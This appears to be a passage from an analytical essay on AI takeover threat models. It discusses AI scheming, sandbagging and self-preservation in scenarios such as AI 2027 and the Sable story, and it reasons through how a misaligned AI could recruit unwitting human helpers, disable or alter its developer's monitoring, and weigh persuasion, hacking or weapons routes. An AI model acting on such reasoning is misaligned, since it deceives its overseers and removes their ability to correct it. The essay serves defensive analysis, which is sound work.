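| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 2,455 people |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 | 42 people |

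Grimes used the lowest of these rates for his main results. At that rate, the limit falls to 1,257 people for ten years, 502 for 25 years and 125 for a century. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known about a fake moon landing, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in less than four years.

Grimes's original paper made a mistake about groups that shrink as members die. Its curves showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling, although a secret that has come out can't become secret again. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula for groups whose size changes. The mistake didn't affect his results for groups of constant size. An AI that stopped using its helpers would reduce its risk of exposure less than deaths do in Grimes's model, because former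 helpers can still talk.

The corrected formula appears again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which describes the process as memoryless, so a secret kept for twenty years is as likely to come out next year as one that began yesterday. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but people may become more loyal with time, or more troubled by what they have done.

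### What three exposed secrets can't show

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Suppose thirty equally large conspiracies each ran for ten years, and three of them were exposed at the end. Someone who knew only about those three would overestimate the leak rate by a factor of ten. Grimes accepts that this bias may exist, but thinks his cautious choices elsewhere more than offset it.

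The main cautious choice was to count the whole staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), 30,000 people, most of whom probably knew nothing about the surveillance. If only 300 people knew, the leak rate was about 100 times higher than Grimes estimated. We don't know how large either error is, so the true rate could be well above or below his figure. Another commenter on the paper, Martin Robbins, pointed out that one of the three estimates is more than 50 times the other two, and argued that nobody could get a general rate from such numbers.

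Hagen thinks the Tuskegee case is enough to refute Grimes. Grimes started counting in 1947, when doctors had penicillin and withheld it, but the researchers had been deceiving the men since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. Hagen is right about the dates, but one long-lasting secret is compatible with Grimes's formula. At his lowest rate, 6,700 people would have about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years. Still, the case shows that we can't dismiss a claim just because it involves thousands of people and several decades.

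The Soviet biological weapons programme is a harder case for Grimes. In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman says it involved something like 50,000 people. The programme expanded in the early 1970s, and its first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989. Grimes's formula gives a secret of that size only about a 5% chance of lasting 16 years. But many workers knew little about the programme's purpose, and the Soviet state could watch them, stop them leaving the country and imprison anyone who talked. A misaligned AI wouldn't have such powers unless it already controlled a state.

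Members also differ in how much they know. Hagen quotes the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, who notes that some people in a conspiracy may be lackeys or may not realise they are taking part. If 300 people had known about a fake moon landing, Grimes's formula would give only a 6% chance of exposure in 50 years. Much better evidence against that theory is that Soviet astronomers tracked the flight, as Hagen mentions, and their government would gladly have exposed a fake. An AI's network would also have to escape the notice of rival companies and governments. Grimes's formula leaves out this risk because it covers only leaks from inside.

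Dentith adds that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden at the NSA, Peter Buxtun at the Public Health Service and Frederic Whitehurst at the FBI each discovered wrongdoing by other people where they worked. So colleagues of an AI's helpers could also expose its network, such as a bank clerk who notices odd payments or an engineer who finds a server that shouldn't be there.

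### Leaks that nobody acts on

Grimes assumes that a single leak is enough to end a conspiracy. Hagen shows that Grimes's own examples contradict this. In 2006 a technician named Mark Klein said that the telephone company AT&T was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data, but little happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm without much effect. Snowden succeeded because he had documents. Buxtun complained about the Tuskegee study several times before he could stop it, and Whitehurst sent his superiors hundreds of letters.

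If only one leak in ten convinces somebody who can act on it, a p of 1% is effectively 0.1%, and the risk of exposure for 50 members over one year falls from 39% to about 5%. People might well disbelieve the first person who claimed that an AI had recruited them for a takeover, since so many stories about autonomous agents have turned out to be exaggerated. But that person could probably show the messages, and the AI's developer could look for the other half of the conversation.

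Hagen also points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. An AI would no longer need to hide once people couldn't stop it, so a leak that took two years to convince anyone might come too late. Shulman's patient AIs, which wait while people build robot armies, would have to keep their secret much longer, but they could manage without any human members.

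### Secrecy and efficiency

The members of a real network have to communicate, and every message could give them away. Criminologists describe this as a trade-off between secrecy and efficiency. A network split into small groups that know nothing about each other is hard to uncover all at once, but it is slow to agree on anything. A network with a central organiser gets more done, but the organiser knows enough to get every member convicted.

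Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied this trade-off in three price-fixing conspiracies among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. In February 1961, a judge sent seven executives to jail and fined the companies nearly $2 million, according to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*. Open Science ASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"* summarises Baker and Faulkner's findings.

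The conspiracies to fix the prices of switchgear and transformers dealt with fairly simple, regular orders. They were decentralised, with a buffer between senior executives and the people below them. Turbines required more complicated decisions, which legal businesses usually decentralise. But the turbine conspiracy was the most centralised of the three, and its members were less likely to be found guilty. The greatest risk to an individual came from holding a central position in a conspiracy, and the next greatest from belonging to a decentralised one.

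This suggests that spreading a network out doesn't always protect its members. But the results concern who was convicted after investigators had uncovered all three conspiracies, so they can't show which structure is best at avoiding discovery. *Conspiracies as Structure and Perception* argues that the whole field has a similar problem, because researchers usually reconstruct secret networks from investigation files and have rarely studied how the networks were discovered.

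More recent cartels also had trouble keeping their secrets while getting things done. The 14 that the Dutch competition authority fined between 2007 and 2012 had lasted about five years on average. Members of one cartel tried to hide evidence by using abbreviations instead of their customers' names. Two abbreviations were so alike that the members exchanged 12 faxes to work out which customer was which, and this created much more evidence.

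Other Dutch cartels kept lists of turnover and minutes of their meetings because the members didn't trust each other to charge the agreed prices. They lasted partly because competitors already met openly at industry associations, so nobody thought it strange to see them together. These cases are a biased sample too, since cartels that keep minutes are easier to punish.

A network helping an AI build and protect its own hardware would have far more to discuss than a cartel, which mostly has to agree on prices and customers.

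### Why members defect

Conscience seems to have been the main motive of Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst, who all had more to lose than to gain by speaking. Conscience could also affect an AI's helpers more as the plan went on. Somebody who happily rents out a warehouse may object once they learn what it is for, so p might jump just when the network most needed its members.

Rewards and fear can also make helpers talk. An AI could offer more money than a government, but it can't promise that the police won't come, and helpers it has threatened may defect once somebody can protect them. Quarrels over money are another danger, as Clive found when Omichund threatened to reveal the plot against the nawab of Bengal.

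Members may also talk because they expect someone else to do it first. The United States Department of Justice offers full immunity only to the first company that reports a cartel, so each member has to worry that another will report first. Suppose a helper gains 2 if everyone stays silent, loses 10 if somebody else reports the network, and gets 0 by reporting it first. The helper does better on average by reporting if the chance that another member will do so exceeds one in six.

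In a group of 19 where each person has a 1% chance of reporting, a member faces about a 16.5% chance that one of the others will report, and should stay silent. Adding one person raises that chance to about 17.4%, which is enough that every member should go to the police.

Real people don't calculate this precisely, but the example shows the problem with treating members as independent, as the leak model does. As in Granovetter's crowd, each person's decision depends on what they expect the others to do. A network could stay silent for years because its members trusted each other, then collapse within a day after a rumour that the police had arrested one of them.

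### An AI at the centre

An AI could rely mainly on unwitting helpers, who have less to reveal. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed around 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. A woman who adjusted dials at the uranium plant in Tennessee could not have told a newspaper much. The Soviet Union still learned the project's secret, because a few of the scientists who understood it, such as Klaus Fuchs, were spies.

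Suppose an AI has 10 witting allies, each with a 1% chance of exposing it in a year, and 1,000 unwitting helpers, each with a 0.01% chance. Either group alone would create about a 10% risk of exposure that year, and together they would create about an 18% risk. The second group gives the AI a hundred times as many helpers for about the same risk. But unwitting helpers haven't agreed to keep any secret, so a courier who opens a parcel and finds something alarming has no reason to protect the sender.

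The leak model also counts only the people who join. Those who refuse an offer know about it too, and there may be many more of them, as the earlier arithmetic on recruitment showed. Hagen cites research on accounting fraud that makes the same point, that anyone the fraudsters approach might report them.

The AI would probably be a more reliable conspirator than a human organiser. It has no family to worry about and can't be tempted with a shorter prison sentence. It could also talk to every helper separately, so helpers wouldn't need to meet and each could betray only their own part. Helpers who never met wouldn't see each other losing confidence, which might keep them from rushing to the police.

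However, this would deprive the AI of what usually holds criminal groups together. Criminals tend to recruit relatives, friends and old colleagues, because a shared past gives them reason to trust each other. In one Dutch cartel of 15 firms, the members arranged the purchase of a bankrupt factory to keep it away from competitors, so each had money at stake in the agreement. An AI's helpers might share only the fact that a stranger sends them messages.

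Those messages would also all lead back to one coordinator. If investigators traced a single conversation to the AI and got access to the computers it ran on, they might find its conversations with everyone else. An AI that works through messages and payments also leaves records with telephone companies, banks and its own developer, whereas two people can agree on something during a walk without leaving any. Investigators can search those records years later, and can use other AIs to do it.

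These records help only if they are accurate and somebody checks them. An AI that had taken control of its developer's monitoring software, as in Shulman's main scenario, could alter the developer's records to hide what it had done. It could not alter a bank's records unless it also broke into the bank's computers.

### Plotters who are rewarded for confessing

Shulman argues in the interview with Patel that AIs plotting a takeover would face a difficulty that no human conspiracy has had. Training pushes AIs towards whatever people rate highly, and developers can give high ratings for evidence of a plot. For example, they could ask an AI to describe a situation in which a copy of it would lie or hide a flaw in a program. They could then create that situation, see what the copy does, and reward the AI if its answer was useful.

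If the AI knows of a test that would expose its own intentions, this training pushes it towards proposing the test. A human revolutionary can give the secret police a dull report, but Shulman's AIs would be like revolutionaries who had to keep writing the report the police would like best, which would be one that exposed the revolution.

Shulman accepts that a perfect AI might get around this by behaving honestly only when it would otherwise be caught. He thinks less capable systems would often misjudge when they were being watched. An AI could also deliberately do badly at finding tests and lose rewards as a result, but he considers this relatively unlikely.

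Patel objected that if you gave a man an electric shock every time a lie detector caught him, he might become a better liar. Shulman replied that polygraphs measure signs such as sweating, which people can learn to control. He hopes for detectors that read an AI's internal workings. Patel's worry still applies if developers train an AI against those detectors, because the training would favour any kind of lie the detectors missed.

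These tests are more powerful because AIs can be copied. A police informer reveals what one group is doing, but other groups may have different intentions. A thousand copies of the same AI are likely to share intentions, so developers could learn about all of them by testing one. If each test had a 0.1% chance of exposing a plot, 1,000 independent tests would have a 63% chance. In practice the tests wouldn't be fully independent, since an AI that recognised one of them would probably recognise others like it.

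All of this works only while people control the computers they train and test the AI on. Human allies could make that period more dangerous for the AI, because each would be another person who might reveal what its developers were trying to find out.

### How many allies are worth the risk?

Matthew Barnett argues that AIs would usually do better by trading than by fighting, partly because even planning a takeover is risky. Somebody may expose the plan early, and every ally it requires makes this more likely.

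His point changes the earlier example in which an AI could expect 85 from a war and 30 from lawful trade. Suppose the AI first needs 50 allies to keep quiet for two years, each with a 1% chance per year of exposing it, and that it gets nothing if any of them does. Its chance of reaching the war undetected is about 37%, so the plan is worth about 31, barely more than the 30 from trade. If it needs 60 allies, the plan is worth only about 25, and the AI should trade.

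Barnett's argument is strongest for plans that require many people to help knowingly. It is much weaker against an AI that can use unwitting helpers or wait for companies to build its robots. Barnett also assumes that lawful trade will remain available. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would have little to lose, so it might try a plan that was very likely to be exposed.

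### When there is nothing to leak

Some ways of gaining power don't require secret helpers. People could openly campaign for AIs to have property rights, vote for a party that promised to let an AI run the economy, or decide that AIs should have a share in government. The leak model doesn't apply to an open movement, because revealing its members' names would give it publicity, and the movement gets stronger as it grows.

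The users who demanded the return of GPT-4o supported an AI openly, on a small scale, and had no reason to hide. Barnett's lawful AIs would also work openly, with customers and contracts. Whether people had freely chosen to give AIs power would depend partly on whether they knew the AIs' goals.

A movement can be completely open while the AI it supports hides its goals. No human would then know the secret. Millions of sincere supporters could talk to journalists every day without revealing it, and neither journalists nor the police could recruit an informer. Developers could discover the deception only by examining the AI itself or by noticing that its actions didn't match its promises.

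Open support also has limits, because opponents can see it growing and organise against it. They can argue with its supporters, pass laws and build rival AIs, which they couldn't do in response to a network they had never heard of. Voters can also take back power they have given away, unless the AI already has enough control over the police, the army or the vote count to ignore an election it loses.

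## How do persuasion-led, cyber-led and weapons-led takeovers differ?

An AI that hid its goals behind an open movement would gain control mainly through persuasion. In other takeover stories, the AI relies mainly on hacking or weapons. The method affects who has to help the AI, when people could notice what it is doing, and whether they could still stop it.

### Winning over the public first

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a 2025 forum post, is about an AI that can change beliefs on a large scale but can't safely seize physical infrastructure. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person, and the cocoon is a layer of public support that protects the AI from a shutdown. The post's imaginary AI, Toddler Shoggoth, needs a large data centre to run and would lose much of its ability if it moved elsewhere. If it tried to build a drone factory or a laboratory, people would notice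 long before either was useful. It might win over the executives who run the data centre, but lawmakers, a public revolt or another country could still shut it down.

So the AI sets out to make a shutdown unpopular. It spreads messages in religious language that people can interpret in different ways. Some people come to revere it, while others read the language as a metaphor for a good partnership between people and machines. A third, more cynical group helps because it expects the AI to win whatever anyone does, much as Singh's officers back the side they expect to win a coup. As the movement grows, politicians become reluctant to act against something so many voters value, and the company keeps the AI running because devoted users are profitable. Supporters also help loosen restrictions on the AI, which lets it reach more people. It tries to gain physical power only after the public is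 no longer an obstacle.

The post's author calls the persuasion-led scenario very uncertain and doesn't claim it is the most likely one. It requires AIs to spend a long time at a stage where they are good at influencing people but can't yet take infrastructure by force. It also works best with a single leading AI. If many developers had capable AIs and quicker ways to take over existed, at least one of those AIs would probably try a quicker way.

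The author scored present conditions out of 10, with higher scores favoring the AI. Planning ability and influence each got 3, and the dominance of a single AI got 2. The highest score, 8, was for how unthinkable it would be to shut AI down or severely restrict it. These are one person's guesses, but the 8 seems reasonable, since so many companies and users already depend on AI. But that dependence protects AI in general more than any particular model. For example, OpenAI limited access to GPT-4o despite its many devoted users.

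The author thinks campaigning is safer for the AI than seizing infrastructure because people watch for open threats and pay less attention to gradual changes in belief. That is plausible for any single message, but a campaign that reaches millions of people also reaches journalists, researchers and rival companies, who could compare what the AI tells different audiences. The AI would also have to keep its supporters for years, and opinions changed by a chatbot tend to drift back. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, around 60% of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o had disappeared after a month. However, those people had talked to the AI only once, while a movement could keep talking to its members.

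Persuasion could also work without a movement, through an assistant that nobody wants to lose. In one fictional story, the finance chief of an AI company admits to just reading and sending the emails the assistant writes each morning, sometimes without knowing who the recipient is. The board members gradually become figureheads. The company builds far more data centres than its services need, and its managers can't explain why. Its safety team keeps finding slight signs of deception but never proof. Like Sotala's corporate adviser, this AI gets its power from people who have found that they benefit from following its advice.

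### Taking over the supervisors' computers

Carl Shulman thinks hacking would probably come before most of the physical steps towards takeover. He told Patel that an AI using robots to shoot people must already have done many things its developers would have punished in training, so their control over it must have failed earlier. That control depends on software that records what the AI does, limits its use of the internet and adjusts it when it misbehaves. Developers may one day also have software that tests it for lies. AIs that controlled the computers running this software could disable these checks.

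The AIs wouldn't have to escape. If they stayed where they were, people would keep supplying them with the best computers and building more. An escaped copy would be easy to store but hard to run. Shulman discusses a model whose files take up 80 terabytes, which would fit on cheap hard disks, but running it would take about 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The AIs could make smaller versions of themselves, but those would lose some abilities.

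Shulman gives two other reasons to expect hacking early on. A very intelligent AI that controlled few physical things would favour methods that depend mainly on knowledge. Our computer security is also much worse than our physical security.

Shulman's patient AIs and Toddler Shoggoth both have to wait. Toddler Shoggoth depends on people knowing about it and objecting if anyone tries to shut it down, while Shulman's AIs avoid shutdown by keeping people from noticing anything wrong. This takes much less persuasion, but a single accurate record from a computer they hadn't compromised might expose them, whereas a popular AI might survive a scandal.

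Shulman's argument shows that supervision has to fail before an AI can openly attack people. Hacking could cause that failure, but so could other things. In the Memetic Cocoon scenario, the company can see that its AI manipulates users and allows it because it makes money, so better computer security wouldn't help.

### What AI can do to a computer network

The evidence for the cyber-led route has grown quickly. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from scouting to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tests of individual hacking skills, which no model could pass before April 2025.

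According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its first ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. AISI reports that a newer version then completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

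AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to the network, Infosecurity Magazine reports of the first results. AISI also warned that the simulation differs from real networks in important ways. But attacks have also happened outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

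None of this shows how an AI could gain political control. An AI that took over a ministry's network could send orders in the minister's name, but an official who received a strange order could ring the minister, and technicians could disconnect the network. Stealing a government's files or stopping its payments would do enormous damage, but it wouldn't make anyone obey the AI. To rule, the AI would need people who kept following its orders after they knew about the break-in, or machines that could do their work.

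The tests are also limited evidence about the attack Shulman describes, in which AIs would have to gain control of the systems their own developer uses to monitor them. An AI company should be much better defended than a small business, but it also gives its AIs access that no outside hacker has, and may ask them to write the monitoring software. Success on The Last Ones makes the necessary skill more believable, but it doesn't show how often an AI could use that skill without being caught by people watching for such an attack.

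### Threatening mass harm

In a weapons-led takeover, an AI gains power because it can kill a very large number of people, though it may never have to. Shulman expects biological weapons to matter most because they need much less heavy equipment than nuclear ones. He told Patel that the threat could give an AI time to build but wouldn't be enough for a takeover on its own.

Nuclear powers deter each other because both would suffer terribly in a war. Shulman worries that deterrence works less well against AIs. Training constantly creates and deletes copies of them, so they may not care about any one copy as long as others survive. But an AI that isn't self-sufficient can't last without people, so governments have reason to doubt that it would carry out a threat of mass destruction. They would have less reason if the AI could choose whom to harm.

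Threats also give people a warning that the other two routes don't, because governments can't give in to a threat they haven't heard. They would learn that they had an enemy while they still controlled most of the world's factories and armies. They could then search for the AI's servers, prepare medical defences and share what they knew.

There is little evidence about how easily an AI could obtain such a weapon. Shulman thinks the Soviet biological weapons programme didn't develop very much, despite its tens of thousands of workers. He blames the technology of the time and expects advanced AI to get much further. But the AI would still need a laboratory, with robots or people to produce the weapon.

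### Two stories that combine the routes

*AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group, uses all three capabilities. It concerns an imaginary American company called OpenBrain. In its "race" ending, the main steps are these:

1. In autumn 2027, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best AI, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.
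2. Agent-4, which also handles the company's computer security, designs a successor called Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests.
3. Agent-5 gives senior officials excellent advice, and they give it more and more freedom.
4. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries build robot factories in a hurry, and by the end of 2028 they are making a million robots a month.
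5. In 2029 the two AIs arrange for a joint successor to replace them. People think this is a peace agreement.
6. In mid-2030, with robots to do the work, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

*AI 2027* deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 irresistible powers of persuasion. It argues that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believe what it tells them. The scenario's summary similarly says that the AI spreads through government easily because officials wanted it anyway. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027 but decides against it, since people could probably still shut it down.

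In "AI 2027", the biological weapons come at the end and contribute little to gaining control. The scenario describes December 2027, two and a half years before the attack, as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of staying in charge. By then Agent-5 has advised officials and perhaps blackmailed one or two, but it has not used violence.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario gives superhuman abilities to only one side. If defenders also had advanced AI, the biological attack would be much less certain to succeed. Defenders' AI would therefore matter a lot for whether people survive, but less for whether they stay in control, because by 2030 the AI's robots could overpower them in other ways. It would matter for control too if defenders already had trustworthy AIs in 2027 and could use them to expose Agent-5.

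The Sable story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends more on hacking and on a great many human helpers. SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable starts to think in a way the company's monitors can't recognise, and arranges its work so that later training will strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. According to page-by-page quotations in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but held back to avoid attention.

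Galvanic then releases Sable to business customers. Copies of it steal the model's files and start an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips, obtained through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. Sable also befriends lonely people, bribes researchers, earns wages as a remote freelancer, and keeps some advanced robots in a barn with an intermediary's help. Some of the people who help it know they are dealing with an AI, but none seems to know its plan.

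Sable still needs people to maintain its data centres, so instead of killing everyone it causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and with so many workers missing, nobody resists automation any longer. Factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. Three years after Sable emerged, it learns how to improve itself without changing its goals, quickly becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs people.

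Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, complains about the wild twists in his review of the book. He prefers the duller story in *AI 2027*, in which people gradually hand the economy to an AI because it makes economic sense. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book as a whole offers theory, parables and the Sable story instead of evidence. AI in Context dropped some of Sable's stranger features from its video version, such as reasoning in strings of numbers, to show that a more capable form of current technology might be enough for a takeover.

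Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would follow this path. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they explain that Sable has many options and that the story arbitrarily follows one. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* adds that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. This is a fair reply to doubts about the barn full of robots, but a weaker reply to doubts that Galvanic would notice nothing, since most of Sable's other options also depend on Galvanic not noticing.

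### A comparison

| | Persuasion-led | Cyber-led | Weapons-led | Mixed (*AI 2027* and Sable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First capability needed | Influencing very large numbers of people | Breaking into the computers that supervise it | Obtaining a weapon and proving that it works | Hiding its goals from its developers |
| Human help needed | Millions of supporters, most of them sincere | Workers who build robots for ordinary reasons | A few people to make the weapon, then governments that give in | Officials, customers and workers who trust it |
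| Speed | Years | A quick break-in, then a wait for robots | A quick threat, then time to build | About three years |
| Visibility | Open movement, hidden goal | Hidden until the robots stop obeying | Open from the first threat | Warning signs that people miss or overrule |
| Main points of failure | A scandal, a rival AI or a shutdown while support is small | One check that the AI can't alter | Governments that doubt the threat or can protect people | Developers who act on early signs |
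| Chance of recovery | Good at first, worse as support grows | Good before there are robots, then very poor | Uncertain, perhaps after huge losses | Very poor after the AI runs industry |
| Evidence today | Short conversations change opinions, but most of the change fades | Models complete simulated attacks on small networks | No known case of an AI with such a weapon | Real examples of some single steps |

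The rows on speed and recovery are rough judgements based on the stories, because nobody has data on either. The cyber-led route has the strongest evidence for its first step, but it also has the longest path from that step to control of a society, since it includes building a robot army.

### Are these really separate routes?

An AI could easily combine these methods. It could hire people with stolen money, blackmail them with material from hacked emails, or lie to someone to get them to open a secure system, as the agent in AISI's test tried to do with the software maintainer. Patel suggested that a superhuman chatbot could produce enough propaganda to destroy a country's morale. Shulman answered that propaganda is no "magic weapon", because people strongly resist persuasion, though it might tip the balance. He told Patel to think of the AI's tools as a portfolio, with each contributing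 something.

It is hard to say which capability is responsible for a takeover. One test is to remove a capability from a story and see whether the AI still wins. *AI 2027* would hardly change if Agent-5 were only an average lobbyist, and by 2030 the AI has enough robots to win without biological weapons. The story depends more on a committee vote in 2027 than on any single ability of the AI. If two members had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4, and there might never have been an Agent-5.

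*AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* is from TakeOverBench, a website that lists the dangerous capabilities each kind of takeover would require. The site claims that such scenarios become possible once AIs have those capabilities. Even if that is true, the scenarios could still be very unlikely, and we can't predict human decisions, such as how a committee will vote, from a list of AI capabilities.

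The overlap also affects how we should combine the risks. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%, as in the earlier example about Sotala's argument. But if all three depend on the same earlier step and that step fails, none of them can succeed.

Making a shared step less likely to succeed helps even if nobody can block it completely. Suppose the step has a 50% chance of succeeding, and each of the three routes then has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one route succeeds is about 24%. Halving the chance of the shared step would cut this to about 12%, while making one route impossible would cut it only to 18%. Defenders should therefore look for steps that many routes share before putting heavy effort into stopping any one route.

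### Is human cooperation a shared step?

In all of these stories, people keep the AI running and help it grow. Toddler Shoggoth needs its company to leave it switched on. Shulman's patient AIs need people to build robots, and the AI with a biological weapon needs governments to hold back while it builds. OpenBrain's committee votes to continue, and Galvanic releases Sable to its customers. The step these stories share is ordinary, unknowing cooperation, at least until AIs can do without it. None of them requires many people to help knowingly.

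If all three kinds of takeover depend on human cooperation, the best defences are those that let people withdraw it in time. Shulman suggests that governments could regulate the chip supply chain before an AI became dangerous. They could also ensure that someone outside an AI company can shut down its data centres. But a shutdown system only helps if someone decides to use it. In *AI 2027*, officials agree to set one up for data centres where anything suspicious happens, but it doesn't save them.

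People also can't withdraw help they don't know they are giving. A worker in a robot factory has no reason to strike if every report indicates that the robots are safe. So the most important defences are those that produce believable warnings, such as records the AI can't alter and inspectors who don't work for the developer. The people who receive the warnings also need a strong enough reason to act. In *AI 2027*, the safety team has worrying but inconclusive evidence, and most of the committee fears losing to China more than it fears Agent-4.

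Rival AIs might provide warnings too. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind, because that looked more realistic at the start of 2026. A competitor's AI could notice that OpenBrain's AI was lying and have good reason to say so. But having more developers also means having more AIs that might attempt a takeover, and rival AIs could make a deal with each other, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Rivals are therefore a safeguard only if at least one is honest with the people it works for.

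Alternatively, an AI might not need human cooperation. That will be true once AIs are self-sufficient, and could be true sooner if an AI invented very fast manufacturing, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 story. Strikes, disloyal officials and suspicious neighbours would then have no effect.

If the last example also had a fourth route that needed nobody's help and had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the total risk would rise from about 24% to about 32%. If people could reliably refuse to cooperate, only the fourth route's 10% would remain. As robots improve, that route becomes more likely, and refusal would prevent a smaller share of the total risk. Defences against it have to work earlier, while people are still deciding how much of their industry and armed forces to automate and whether they can trust the AIs that would run them.
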